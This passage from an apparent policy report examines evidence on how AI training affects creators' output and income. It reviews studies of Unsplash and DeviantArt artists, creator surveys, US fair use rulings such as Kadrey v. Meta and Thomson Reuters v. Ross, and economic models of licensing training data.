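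The missing figure probably differs between markets. Openly licensed photographs may be enough to teach a model what a tennis ball looks like, so a stock photographer might lose nearly as many sales to a generator trained without protected pictures as to one trained with them. But a model trained without any pictures from *Genshin Impact*, the video game with the highest share of AI pictures in the Pixiv study, would have trouble drawing its characters. Most of the AI competition that the game's fan artists face may therefore depend on protected works, including the game company's own.

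## Do creators produce or share less when their works train models?

Creators may react to the training itself, even before any generated output competes with their work. They can make less, publish less in the open, or change what they make. Suppose an illustrator draws ten pictures a month and posts them all on an open website, then learns that a developer trains on the site's pictures. If the illustrator now draws only six, four pictures never exist. If the illustrator still draws ten but shows four only to paying subscribers, those four exist, but the public and developers cannot see them. Either way, the illustrator's monthly uploads to the site fall from ten to six. If the illustrator keeps posting ten pictures but switches from dragons to comics because AI models draw dragons better, the number of uploads does not change.

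### Photographers whose pictures entered a training dataset

In the summer of 2020, Unsplash, a free stock photo website, released 25,000 pictures as a dataset for training AI, including commercial systems. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers who had pictures in the dataset with those who had none.

The early date makes this a better test of how creators respond to training than the marketplace studies are. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were not publicly available until 2022, so AI pictures had not yet taken anyone's customers. The photographers could react only to the training, or to competition they expected from it later. They were also giving their pictures away on Unsplash, so they had no sales there to lose.

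Photographers with pictures in the dataset cut their new uploads by about 38% relative to the comparison group. About 4.5% of them deleted their accounts, against 3.8% of the comparison group. That is only seven extra departures per thousand photographers, so unless those seven uploaded far more than the rest, most of the decline came from people who stayed and uploaded less.

Professionals and more successful photographers reacted more strongly than amateurs and less successful ones. A professional who gives away some pictures to attract paying clients has more to fear from a model that can imitate them. But photographers with large portfolios were also more likely to have a picture in the dataset, so photographers in the dataset may have differed from the others from the start.

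The variety and novelty of the pictures also changed, which *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) summarises as a shift towards pictures with keywords similar to those of existing ones. Most of this shift came from a change in who kept contributing. If a photographer of rare insects stops uploading and a photographer of sunsets carries on, the site's new pictures become more alike, although neither has changed subjects. The Unsplash data are therefore weak evidence that training changes what individual photographers make.

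Peukert and colleagues found no change in what the Unsplash photographers posted on Instagram, which suggests that they were mainly withholding pictures from Unsplash rather than taking fewer.

### Digital artists on DeviantArt

Lin found a similar pattern on DeviantArt, one of the largest websites for showing and selling digital art. On 11 November 2022 the site introduced an image generator called DreamUp and included all its members' works in the training data by default. Artists protested, and some closed their accounts. Two days later, the site changed the default to exclude works unless the artist agreed.

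The study follows 4,388 digital artists and 559 craft artists, who post photographs of things they make, such as jewellery, dolls and woodwork. None of them labelled any work as AI-generated. After DreamUp arrived, the digital artists posted 21% fewer works than they would have if they had followed the craft artists' trend. They had been posting an average of 1.43 works a month, so that is between three and four fewer works a year.

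The size of the fall depends on the statistical method. Lin's main estimate uses a Poisson regression, which suits counts with many zeros, because artists posted nothing in about 70% of the monthly observations. An ordinary linear regression gives a 12% fall, which could easily be due to chance. Limiting the influence of the most extreme months gives a 14% fall. All the artists had produced work that DeviantArt considered good enough to feature, and Kim and colleagues think samples of such popular creators overstate the decline.

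DeviantArt's default also covered the craft artists' photographs. The 21% fall is therefore the additional reaction, beyond that of the craft artists, of artists whose work AI can easily imitate. It provides little evidence of how artists would react to training by a model that could not compete with them. Other image generators had also become publicly available in the preceding four months, so part of the fall may have been a reaction to them rather than to DreamUp.

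Lin tested whether the artists were making less or only sharing less by looking at 1,467 of them who also had professional or business accounts on Instagram. Their DeviantArt posts fell by 24%, while their Instagram posts fell by only 6%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Many artists post the same picture on both sites, so they can stop posting on DeviantArt without posting more on Instagram. Lin concludes that the artists withheld work rather than producing less.

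That conclusion is plausible but stronger than the data support. The standard error on the Instagram estimate is 0.07, which makes the data compatible with anything from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 8%. For the same artists, the DeviantArt data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 42% to no change, so the two ranges overlap. The artists may have created a little less as well as hiding some of their work. Instagram posts also do not count pictures that an artist never shows anyone.

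The works the artists withheld were no better than the ones they posted, judging by likes and comments on Instagram. Artists with many downloads or favourites did not cut back more than other artists, but the more successful photographers on Unsplash did cut back more than their peers. Lin could not properly measure how many artists left, because some had deleted their accounts before data collection began.

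Views per work did not fall noticeably, so Lin doubts that the artists stopped posting because AI pictures had taken their audience. In slides from a later talk, *Hiding From Generative AI* (2025), Lin says the likelier reason is anger or fear of future competition. The estimate for views is too imprecise to rule out a drop of a quarter, but evidence from LOFTER, another art website, also supports Lin's explanation. Lin reports that Huang, Fu and Ghose found that artists there posted 40% to 50% fewer works after the site introduced an image generator, and that the decline persisted after the site removed it.

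Artists who withhold pictures to keep them out of training data also hide them from human viewers. Blocking only crawlers, the programs that collect training data, would avoid this. UC San Diego's *How Can Visual Artists Protect Their Work from AI Crawlers?* reports that most artists lack access to tools for blocking crawlers or do not know how to use them.

### What creators report in surveys

Surveys can cover creators' income and reasons, which upload counts cannot show. *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* (Liang, Barrington and colleagues, 2025) reports a Macquarie University survey of members of the Australian Society of Authors, which supported the project and encouraged them to take part. *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* (University of Cambridge) describes a survey by Cambridge researcher Clementine Collett, published with the Institute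 for the Future of Work. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) recruited artists for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* at a convention, through personal contacts and on social media.

| Survey | Respondents | Dates | Losses blamed on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 419 Australian authors and illustrators | November to December 2024 | 7% certain they had lost work, 18% thought it possible |
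| University of Cambridge | 258 published UK novelists | February to May 2025 | 39% had lost income |
| Jiang and colleagues | 378 professional visual artists, most of them in the United States | October 2025 to January 2026 | 54% had lost income |

Almost half of the illustrators who answered a 2026 survey by Britain's Association of Illustrators said they had lost work to AI, according to Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026).

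The three surveys in the table asked different questions of people in different professions, so the table does not establish a rising trend. Neither the Australian nor the Cambridge account gives a response rate, and the survey of visual artists cannot have one, because nobody knows how many artists saw the invitation.

People who choose to answer a survey can differ a lot from those who don't. Suppose an association has 1,000 members and 200 have lost work to AI. If half of those 200 answer a survey about AI, but only a tenth of the other 800 do, 100 of the 180 replies, or 56%, will report a loss, even though only 20% of members had one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that presenting their survey as a study of AI's effects on work may have attracted people with stronger and more negative views. Of their respondents, 99% disliked generative AI.

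Respondents also have to guess at causes. An illustrator who loses a client rarely learns whether the client used AI, hired someone cheaper or cut the budget. Creators know even less about whether developers have trained on their work. In Valerie Vaz MP's *Brave New World?*, a summary of a report with evidence from more than 10,000 British creators, 99% say that developers have taken their work without consent. Only 13% of the Australian respondents were certain that developers had trained on their work.

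*Brave New World?*, a survey by Britain's Association of Photographers, reports that its members' income fell by 142% in one year. Income cannot fall by more than 100% unless it becomes a loss, so this figure is probably wrong. The survey also reports that members uploaded 46% fewer photographs to their own websites. That would be direct evidence that they are publishing less, but the doubtful income figure is a reason to treat it with caution.

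Employment statistics avoid the problem of who chooses to answer a survey, but they don't show why jobs were lost. Politano (2026) reports in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* that the American creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years. He considers it extremely difficult to prove what share of those losses AI caused, partly because media firms say little about their use of AI. They do so in part to protect the legal basis for their copyrights, so the human authorship rule makes AI's effect on jobs harder to measure.

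The surveys provide more evidence about whether creators would permit training than about whether they intend to produce less. In the Cambridge survey, 93% of novelists would probably or definitely opt out of training if the law let developers use any work whose author had not objected. Of the Australian respondents, 79% would not allow training on their existing works even for payment, and 77% said the same of future works. These answers don't establish a drop in output, because an author can refuse permission and still write as many books as before. A few of the visual artists did describe giving up. One costume designer planned to leave for a doctorate outside art, and an illustrator had seen younger artists abandon the field. Others had changed how they work, such as by choosing clients who reject AI or recording themselves drawing to prove that they made the work.

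### From income to creation

The economic case for copyright predicts that creators will produce less if they expect to earn less, and history offers some support for this. According to Lin's summary, Giorcelli and Moser (2020) found that the number and quality of new operas both increased in the parts of Italy where Napoleon's military campaign brought copyright laws. This evidence is unusually good because the laws were imposed from outside. If the states with the busiest opera houses had chosen to adopt copyright themselves, it would be hard to tell whether the laws had led to more operas or the reverse.

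But those composers gained a right they had not had before. A composer whose works train a model today can still stop other people from copying them, and loses income only if buyers choose generated music or if training would otherwise have earned a fee. Training should therefore affect new work less than abolishing copyright would, but the opera study cannot be used to estimate how much less.

A more recent loss of income had less effect. Several studies found that file sharing reduced music sales, but Lin reports that Waldfogel found no significant change in the quality of new recorded music after the file-sharing service Napster appeared. Cheaper recording and distribution may have made up for some of the lost income.

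Many people also create for reasons other than money. In a survey by Ditto Music, a music distributor, 74% of independent musicians said they had earned less than $1,000 in the previous year (Houghton, *74% Of Musicians Earned Under $1K, 82% Can't Afford to Tour*, 2026). People who release music for so little are unlikely to stop because they earn slightly less. But projects that need years of full-time work or a large budget depend more on income.

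Income from other work also affects how much creators produce. The median British author earned only 7,000 pounds in 2022, and Collett says in the University of Cambridge article that most authors rely on jobs such as copywriting and translation, which AI is taking over. Copyright in novels doesn't protect income from those jobs. A novelist who loses 10,000 pounds a year in copywriting income may have to take a full-time job and write fewer novels, even if readers never choose AI novels over human ones.

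Motives other than money can also make creators react more strongly to training. The Unsplash photographers earned nothing from their uploads but still withheld pictures. If most Australian authors would refuse training at any price, as they told Liang and colleagues, a fee will not persuade creators to release all the work they withhold. But some of these authors might accept a real offer, since they gave up no money by refusing a hypothetical one.

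AI also reduces the work of creating. *New Report Examines Writers' Attitudes Toward AI* (Publishers Weekly, 2025) describes a survey of 1,481 writers commissioned by Gotham Ghostwriters and Bernoff.com. Of those writers, 61% used AI tools, and these users believed the tools made them 31% more productive on average. Only 7% of all respondents had published AI-generated text. If the AI users are right about their productivity, their income per piece could fall by about 24% before they earned less per hour, since 1 / 1.31 is about 0.76. Fiction authors were much warier of AI than other writers, so fewer of them would benefit.

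On DeviantArt, the increase in works from easier creation roughly offset the decrease from withholding. Lin estimates that artists who adopted AI posted 55% to 60% more after DreamUp arrived, although the linear estimates are lower and could be due to chance. The 539 adopters in the sample had each been posting about 5.3 works a month, so a 55% increase comes to roughly 1,560 extra works a month. The 4,388 digital artists who did not use AI posted about 1,320 fewer a month. The site therefore had slightly more pictures, but fewer by artists working without AI, whose pictures developers most need for training.

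### Why developers train anyway

If training drives creators away, developers may have less new work to train on later. Peukert and colleagues extrapolate that releasing the whole Unsplash catalogue for training would have cut uploads by about 39%, though their introduction gives the figure as half. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* explains that the quality of future AI output could suffer without new and diverse human work. OECD's *From scraping to ethical sharing* (2026) reports that industry leaders already warn of "peak data". In Yang and Zhang's model, a developer with no unused material depends on the work people continue to make without AI.

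Each developer may still gain by training without permission, because it keeps the whole benefit and bears only part of the harm. Suppose there are ten similar developers, and each can earn 5 million dollars now by training on new works without permission. Each developer's training also leads creators to withhold works that would have been worth 8 million dollars to the ten developers together, or 0.8 million to each. A developer therefore gains 5 − 0.8 = 4.2 million by training, whatever the others do. But if all ten train, each gains 5 million and loses 10 × 0.8 = 8 million, leaving it 3 million worse off than if none had trained.

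If training earns a developer g and costs all n developers a total of L, split equally, the developer will train whenever g is greater than L / n, but the developers as a group lose whenever g is less than L. Suppose L is 8 million and g is 5 million. A single developer with no rivals would bear the whole loss and would not train. With ten developers, each would bear only 0.8 million of the loss from its own training, so each would still train even if the lack of copyright in the output reduced g to 1 million.

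A developer would also gain little by being the only one to abstain from training on copyrighted works. A photographer who stops posting because of one company's training withholds new pictures from every company, including those that ask permission. If creators have already withdrawn because of earlier training, the next developer to train does even less additional harm, and so has even less reason to abstain.

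The loss also comes later and affects some developers more than others. Creators can withhold new works, but they cannot take back copies that a developer has already made. A developer with a large archive may even gain an advantage over a new rival that finds less to collect. That would give the developer less reason to keep creators willing to publish.

A website that depends on the artists it hosts has different incentives. DeviantArt risked losing members, uploads and visitors because of its own decision, and it changed its default within two days. A developer that collects pictures from thousands of websites bears little of that loss.

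## How courts have weighed competition from AI output

A developer would bear more of that loss if it had to pay creators for training on their works. In the United States, whether it must pay usually depends on fair use, especially the fourth factor, harm to the market for the original. Judges can weigh only the harms that the parties argue and the evidence they bring. A developer may win because the kind of harm the creators suffered does not count under the law, or because the creators failed to prove a harm that does. In June 2025, two judges in the same court ruled within two days of each other that training was fair use, one for each of these reasons.

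### The Copyright Office's view of market dilution

A month earlier, the Copyright Office had released a pre-publication version of its report on training. The Office accepted that training often serves a transformative purpose, meaning that the developer uses the works for something new instead of just offering them again. This favours fair use under the first factor. But according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *US Copyright issues pre-publication version of 3rd report on AI training* (2025), the report seemed on balance to favour copyright holders, and its biggest surprise was its support for the new and untested theory that market dilution counts as harm under the fourth factor.

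The Office admitted that this was "uncharted territory", in a passage quoted in *US Copyright Office draft on AI training is sparking controversy*. It argued that the law covers any "effect" on the potential market for a work. AI systems generate so much material so quickly that authors face more competition for sales, and audiences have more trouble finding those authors' works. For example, the Office said that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, readers will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the model was trained on.

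Authors can become harder to find even if no reader prefers a generated book. Suppose a shop's website shows each visitor 20 of its 200 new romances, chosen at random, so each book has a 10% chance of appearing. If the shop adds 600 generated romances, each book's chance falls to 20 in 800, or 2.5%. Real shops also rank books by past sales, which helps established authors more than beginners.

The Office also counted lost licence fees as a harm where a market for training licences exists or is likely to develop. Its views can influence judges but do not bind them.

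### Bartz v. Anthropic: competition the law ignores

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025 that the training was fair use. He did not extend that ruling to the pirated copies Anthropic had kept in a permanent library, and the company later settled that part of the case.

The authors argued that Claude would help people produce books that compete with theirs, but they did not claim that it gave users copies of their books. Alsup compared their complaint to an objection to "training schoolchildren to write well", which could also lead to an "explosion of competing works". *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), which a colleague in the Northern District of California issued two days after Alsup's ruling, quotes this comparison. In his view, copyright law exists to encourage original works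 and does not protect authors from this kind of competition.

The comparison between AI training and human reading fits well with the rule that style and genre are free for anyone to use. Under that rule, a novelist has no claim against a reader who learns from the novelist's books and then writes a better one. The comparison fits less well with the rule that copying normally requires permission, because training involves copying a book and reading does not.

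Under Alsup's reasoning in *Bartz*, competition from AI-generated books would not be a legal harm even if it halved the authors' income. The ruling is therefore not evidence that AI output does authors little damage.

### Kadrey v. Meta: a harm nobody proved

Thirteen authors sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

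Chhabria considered three ways in which training might harm the market for a book. First, a model might reproduce the book, so that people read the output instead. Llama did not do this to any meaningful extent, since neither side's expert could get it to produce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even with prompts designed for the purpose. In *Google Books*, judges had allowed a search tool that could show scattered snippets adding up to 16% of a book. Second, the plaintiffs argued that they had lost fees for licensing their books as training data. This was their main argument, and Chhabria rejected it as circular. The third was market dilution, which he thought was a much better argument, but the plaintiffs had barely made it.

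The Supreme Court has said that the fourth factor covers only "the harm of market substitution". Chhabria reasoned that dilution qualifies, because a reader who buys a generated romance instead of a human-written one has substituted one for the other. A harsh review can also reduce an author's sales, but it does not substitute for the book.

Chhabria also explained why dilution had rarely mattered before. Most fair use cases involve a single later work, which can take only a few sales from the original unless it is nearly a copy. If a novel earns its author $40,000 a year and each similar book diverts $2, one such book makes no noticeable difference, but 10,000 of them divert $20,000. He called the comparison with schoolchildren "inapt" because one person with a model can generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the time it would take to write them.

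### The works Chhabria thought most exposed

Chhabria expected the damage to vary a great deal between works:

| More exposed | Less exposed |
|---|---|
| Lesser-known biographies of Lyndon B. Johnson | Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* |
| Typical romance and spy novels | Classics such as *The Catcher in the Rye* |
| New and little-known authors | Authors whose names sell their books |
| News, magazine articles and gardening guides | Memoirs and autobiographies |

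Chhabria also expected generated images to have a large effect on the market for pictures. He explained that some works are more functional than others. Someone who reads a news article mostly wants a clear and accurate account, while a novel's readers may care about its tone, characters and plot, and about whether a person wrote it. Readers also choose some books because of the author. He doubted that generated novels would hurt sales of Agatha Christie's novels, but thought they could keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

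The marketplace data partly support these predictions. Human artists lost sales when a stock image site allowed AI pictures, and the number of new e-books grew fastest in nonfiction. But romance books had one of the lowest shares of AI text on Amazon, so they may be less exposed to competition from AI than he assumed.

By this reasoning, most of the *Kadrey* plaintiffs were among the authors least threatened by competition from AI output, and a group of unknown romance novelists would have had a stronger case.

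### What evidence was missing

The authors did not mention dilution in their complaint. When Meta asked for judgment, they pointed to an expert's brief discussion of press reports that AI books were flooding Amazon. Chhabria said this left four questions unanswered:

- Could Llama itself generate such books, or would it soon be able to?
- Did the books compete with these plaintiffs' works, such as Sarah Silverman's memoir or Rachel Louise Snyder's book on domestic violence?
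- How many sales did the competition take, and would the number grow?
- How would the market differ if developers could not train on copyrighted books?

Meta had to prove fair use, because fair use is a defence. It offered expert evidence that the release of Llama 3 had no visible effect on the plaintiffs' sales in the period after the release. This evidence did not rule out later harm, but the plaintiffs had no data to rebut it.

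They asked Chhabria to infer the harm, as an appeals court had done when the Internet Archive gave away digital copies of whole books. That inference took one step, since readers would obviously take a free copy of the same book. Chhabria would have had to infer five things: that people can use Llama to create competing books, that they will do so, that readers will buy these instead of human-written books, that the plaintiffs' own books will lose sales, and that training on copyrighted books made Llama meaningfully better at creating the competing books. If each step had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would have only about a 33% chance of being true.

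The 2026 sales data for self-published fiction now provide better evidence on some of these points. They show that books with AI text can sell on a large scale. But they do not identify which models produced the text, and they cannot show how the market would look if developers had trained only on free and licensed text.

Meta's victory was narrow because the ruling covers only these thirteen authors. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) describes Chhabria's support for dilution as dicta, meaning remarks that were not needed to decide the case, so other judges do not have to follow it.

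### Thomson Reuters v. Ross: a substitute that won customers

On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to decide whether AI training was fair use. It upheld a judgment against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had built a search tool for lawyers.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each court opinion. Anyone may copy the opinions, but the headnotes are copyrighted. Ross wanted its tool to answer plain-language questions with relevant passages from opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The memo writers took many questions from headnotes, and the passages graded "great" were usually those Westlaw had linked to the same headnote. The trial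 judge found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used Westlaw's headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's own and had hoped to compete with Westlaw directly. Ross advertised against Westlaw, charged similar prices, and won over some law firms. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had no comparable evidence that a particular product had drawn customers away from them in a particular market.

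According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, Ross's main defence was that it had used the headnotes only for training and never showed them to customers. The judges replied that Westlaw and Ross both used them to help people find the relevant law, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". Thomson Reuters won on the fourth factor because Ross was building a market substitute for Westlaw. Ross could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions, but the headnotes were quicker to use, and the judges did not accept convenience as a justification.

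The opinion states that Ross's tool was not generative AI, since it returned existing passages and created no new expression. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether a large volume of new works counts as harm. Lawyers still expect to test how far the ruling extends almost immediately in pending AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, titled its analysis *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). Authors Alliance objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the decision does "a disservice to fair use".

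If other judges also focus on the finished product's purpose rather than the training, the result may depend on what a developer sells. An image generator marketed as a cheaper source of stock pictures resembles Ross's tool more closely than a general assistant does. But many models serve both kinds of purpose, and *Ross* gives little guidance on how to weigh a product that competes with some of its training works but is unrelated to most of the others.

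### Whether dilution should count

Meta argued in *Kadrey* that output can cause legal harm only if it infringes. A group of law professors and an article by Matthew Sag supported this position. Copyright has never allowed a romance novelist to stop others from writing romances. An author may sell a competing novel that copies no protected expression, and critics of the dilution theory see no reason this should change when thousands of people do the same.

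Meta also relied on cases in which judges let game companies copy a console maker's code to learn how to make compatible products, even though those products competed with the console maker's own. Chhabria distinguished these cases because the game companies wanted only the functional parts of the code, which copyright does not protect. A language model learns from word choice, word order and syntax, which are how authors express their ideas. The Google Books search tool would have worked just as well on gibberish, but a language model needs good writing. On this view, authors are competing with a product built from the protected part of their own work.

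The argument is strongest when a model imitates particular authors. In the fine-tuning experiment described earlier, training on an author's books made the imitation much closer. The argument is weaker for a gardening guide or a news report, where much of the value lies in facts that anyone may use. Yet Chhabria considered these among the works most exposed to competition from AI output. Copyright protects the way a gardening writer explains pruning, but a reader who only wants to know when to prune may not care about the wording. Writers who lose the most sales may therefore find it hardest to show that the competing output drew on their expression.

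The fourth factor matters only when a developer has copied protected works and needs a defence. This answers another possible objection, that dilution would in effect give authors ownership of a genre. A developer that trained only on public-domain and licensed text could generate any number of romances without owing romance novelists anything.

For this reason, Chhabria compared the actual market with one in which developers had not trained on copyrighted books, rather than one without AI. In the earlier example of artists who lose 32 picture sales a month to AI, only the 12 sales lost because of training on protected pictures count. If a generator trained only on free and licensed pictures would have taken 31 of the 32, only one lost sale would count, even though the artists would still lose 32.

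Under the fourth fair use factor, courts also consider what would happen if the same conduct became widespread. Chhabria could therefore consider the effect of training on copyrighted books in general. This makes dilution easier to prove than if each author had to show the effect of their own books, because removing one novelist's books from the training data would hardly change a large model.

### Whether lost training fees count

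A developer who would have paid a novelist $50 for a training licence, but trains without one, owes that fee only if training requires permission, which is the question the judge has to answer. If the judge counted the unpaid fee as a loss before answering it, almost any fair use defence would fail, because a critic who quotes a paragraph could also have paid the author for it.

Chhabria avoided this circularity by refusing to count lost licence fees as harm when the use is transformative. It therefore did not matter whether a market for training licences existed, although the two sides had argued about it at length. Meta had considered spending up to $100 million on licences before it turned to pirate libraries. Alsup also rejected the claim for lost fees, though he and Chhabria disagreed about dilution.

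The trial judge in *Ross*, Stephanos Bibas, took the opposite view. He wrote in February 2025 that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", as Ballard Spahr (2025) reports. It did not matter to him whether Thomson Reuters had used its data to train its own search tools. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Bibas did not consider Ross's use transformative, while Chhabria considered Meta's use highly transformative. The appeals court's finding that Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw does not depend on whether a market for training data exists.

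Supporters of counting lost licence fees can point to *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 case about an oil company that photocopied journal articles for its researchers. The appeals court counted the publishers' lost fees because a working system for selling photocopying licences already existed. An existing market gives judges evidence of lost fees that is independent of the author's claim. But the reasoning can still be partly circular, since some developers may buy licences only because they fear losing in court. If judges then treat those purchases as proof of a market, developers become more likely to lose.

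License fees also don't measure everything a copyright owner can lose. Thomson Reuters refused to license its headnotes to Ross, presumably because keeping them from a competitor earned it more than licensing them would have. The harm it proved was the loss of Westlaw customers.

### Competition from works without an author

The human authorship rule gives creators another argument. The schoolchildren in Alsup's comparison may grow up to write original works, which copyright law exists to encourage. But American law does not treat a novel generated from a single prompt as a work of authorship. Generated novels could therefore take sales from the works that the law is meant to encourage without adding any new works of authorship. If judges accepted this argument, the lack of copyright in AI output would count against developers.

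This argument weakens the comparison with schoolchildren, which assumes that the competing works have the same legal status, but it is less persuasive about the purpose of copyright. The Supreme Court has described the goal as "broad public availability of literature, music, and the other arts", and Chhabria begins his discussion of the law with that phrase. A generated guidebook that anyone may copy is more widely available than a protected one. Creators can answer that copyright makes works available by giving people a reason to create them, and that readers will eventually have less to choose from if fewer people do.

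The argument also covers only part of what models produce. If a writer generates a draft and thoroughly rewrites it, copyright can protect the result. Chhabria thought that Llama would probably help people create new expression, and he counted this slightly in Meta's favour. A judge who wanted to use the lack of copyright in AI output against a developer would therefore need to know how much of the competing output contains human authorship. Detection software cannot measure this, because it estimates how much of a text came from a model, not how much creative control a person had.

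Competition from unowned works is also not always a legal wrong. A publisher may sell cheap reprints of Jane Austen even if they take sales from living novelists and add no new work of authorship. This differs from the AI case because the publisher has not copied the living novelists' books. The lack of an owner therefore cannot settle the matter without the supporters' other claim, that developers built the competing product from protected works.

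### Why the output does not need an owner

The fourth factor concerns the market for the original work, regardless of whether anyone owns the product that competes with it. *Ross* shows how little that ownership can matter. Ross's tool answered questions with passages from court opinions, which anyone may copy. Judges wrote those passages, but Ross had no more right to stop people from copying them than if a model had written them. Ross still charged about as much as Westlaw and attracted some of its customers, because they were paying for a tool that found the right passage. When Ross closed in 2021, it blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

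The *Kadrey* record contains similar evidence about developers' incentives. Meta lets anyone download Llama for free, with some restrictions, but it expected to earn $2 billion to $3 billion from generative AI in 2025 and $460 billion to $1.4 trillion over the following ten years. Its employees were eager to obtain books for training, and one called them the "best resources we can think of". The forecasts are Meta's own and cover more than Llama, but they suggest that Meta did not expect its income to depend on owning what users generate.

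The lack of an owner can still change the size of each harm:

| Harm to the original's market | Effect if nobody owns the output |
|---|---|
| The output reproduces the original | None, because the original's owner still has rights in the copied expression |
| A rival tool replaces the original | Little, if customers pay for the tool |
| Many similar works dilute sales | More harm if free copies spread, less if fewer people generate works to sell |
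| The creator loses a training fee | A smaller loss if developers would have paid less |

The lack of copyright in AI output can either increase or reduce market dilution. Chhabria thought magazine articles would suffer especially if people gave generated ones away, which is more likely when anyone can copy them freely. But someone who hoped to license a generated character may not bother to create it without copyright. Free copying probably matters more for articles and stock pictures, and the lost licensing incentive matters more for characters.

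Creators who defeat a fair use defence may not want the developer to stop training. Chhabria expected that developers would usually pay for a licence instead, and he called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against them would halt the technology. He wrote that if the works are as necessary as developers claim, the developers will find a way to pay for them.

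## Economic theory: what paying for training data would change

Economists disagree about how licence payments would affect creators, mainly because they make different assumptions about who can bargain and how strong the buyer is.

### The bargaining case for licensing

Suppose training on a novelist's books would add $80 to a developer's earnings and cost the novelist $30 in lost sales. If the developer needs permission, any fee between $30 and $80 leaves both better off, so they should be able to agree on one. If the novelist stood to lose $100 instead, no fee would suit both, and the developer would leave the books out. Having to pay makes the developer take the novelist's loss into account. A developer that can train for free would use the books in both cases.

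*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) explains that supporters of strong copyright take this argument from the economist Ronald Coase. If the law makes clear who holds a right, the parties can trade it until it belongs to whoever values it most. The argument does not depend on who owns the output, since the developer's $80 could come entirely from subscriptions.

The usual objection is that reaching so many agreements costs too much. In the earlier example, 200,000 books add $10 million to a model's earnings, or $50 a book. If finding each author and agreeing terms costs $60 a book, the developer would spend $12 million to earn $10 million, so it would buy no licences, even if training did the authors no harm. An article on ProMarket argues that licensing on this scale will never be realistic for large language models, despite the deals developers have already made.

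### When nobody can negotiate

In Yang and Zhang's model a regulator sets the payment, so nobody has to bargain. In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, considers what copyright should look like if bargaining is impossible and no regulator sets a fee. Gans assumes that full copyright would then keep protected works out of training, because the damages for using them without permission would be too high, so the choice is between no training on these works and training on them for free.

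In a September 2024 draft, Gans analyzes a simple case. A creator chooses the quality of a work, x, at a cost of x²/2. The developer chooses the quality of its AI, y, at a cost of y²/2 if it does not train on the works and y²/[2(1 + γx)] if it does, so γ measures how much human works help the AI. Training also causes leakage, meaning that buyers of the AI product can sometimes use it to get a particular work, or an imitation of it, without paying the creator. Nobody knows in advance how much any one work will leak.

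Creators who expect a share E of their work's value to leak put less into it. They choose a quality of (1 − E)/4 instead of 1/4. Free training is still better for society than full copyright if

γ > E² / [2(1 − E)]

γ has to exceed 0.04 / 1.6 = 0.025 at an expected leakage of 20%, and 0.25 at 50%. The first threshold is very low, since at γ = 0.025 training improves the AI by only half a percent. Free training does so well partly because creators who make less valuable works also spend less on them, and partly because Gans counts as a benefit the enjoyment of people who get a work through the AI but would never have bought it. Someone who cares mainly about the supply of new human work would want a higher threshold.

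Gans then proposes a third rule, liability after the fact. The developer may train on everything, but any creator whose loss exceeds a set threshold can claim the lost profits. He compares this to a tax on pollution, which lets a factory operate but makes it pay for the damage. If the threshold is zero, creators expect full compensation and put as much into their works as they would without AI.

An earlier draft by Gans, from April 2024, also covers smaller AI models whose developers can identify and negotiate with the owner of each work. The table uses the formulas from both drafts, with leakage of 20% and γ = 0.2. Welfare is the value of human works and AI to consumers, minus the cost of making them.

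| Rule | Quality of human works | Quality of AI | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copyright, no bargaining | 0.250 | 1.000 | 0.563 |
| Free training | 0.200 | 1.040 | 0.580 |
| Liability for all losses | 0.250 | 1.050 | 0.594 |
| Full copyright, with bargaining | 0.275 | 1.055 | 0.600 |

Full copyright is the worst of these rules if the parties cannot bargain and the best if they can. A negotiated licence does slightly better than liability because damages only replace a creator's lost sales, while a licence fee also gives the creator part of the value the work adds to the AI. That share gives the creator a reason to make better work.

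Liability works only if the developer can afford the damages. In this example it can, because training raises its profit by 0.025 and the expected damages are 0.0125. Gans acknowledges that calculating damages would also have costs. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* could not show that they had lost any sales, and under this rule every claimant would need to show how many they had lost. A high threshold would avoid many small lawsuits but could leave large total losses uncompensated. If training cost each of 100,000 authors $200 a year, it might be that none would qualify, although together they would lose $20 million a year.

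Leakage also differs from market dilution. Gans's model fits well when a reader asks a chatbot for the contents of a particular guidebook, but less well when a reader buys one of 600 generated romances, because that romance may not imitate any particular author's book.

### A buyer strong enough to underpay

According to Dai and colleagues, strong copyright can fail creators even if negotiating costs nothing. In their model, a single developer buys works from many creators and sets the price.

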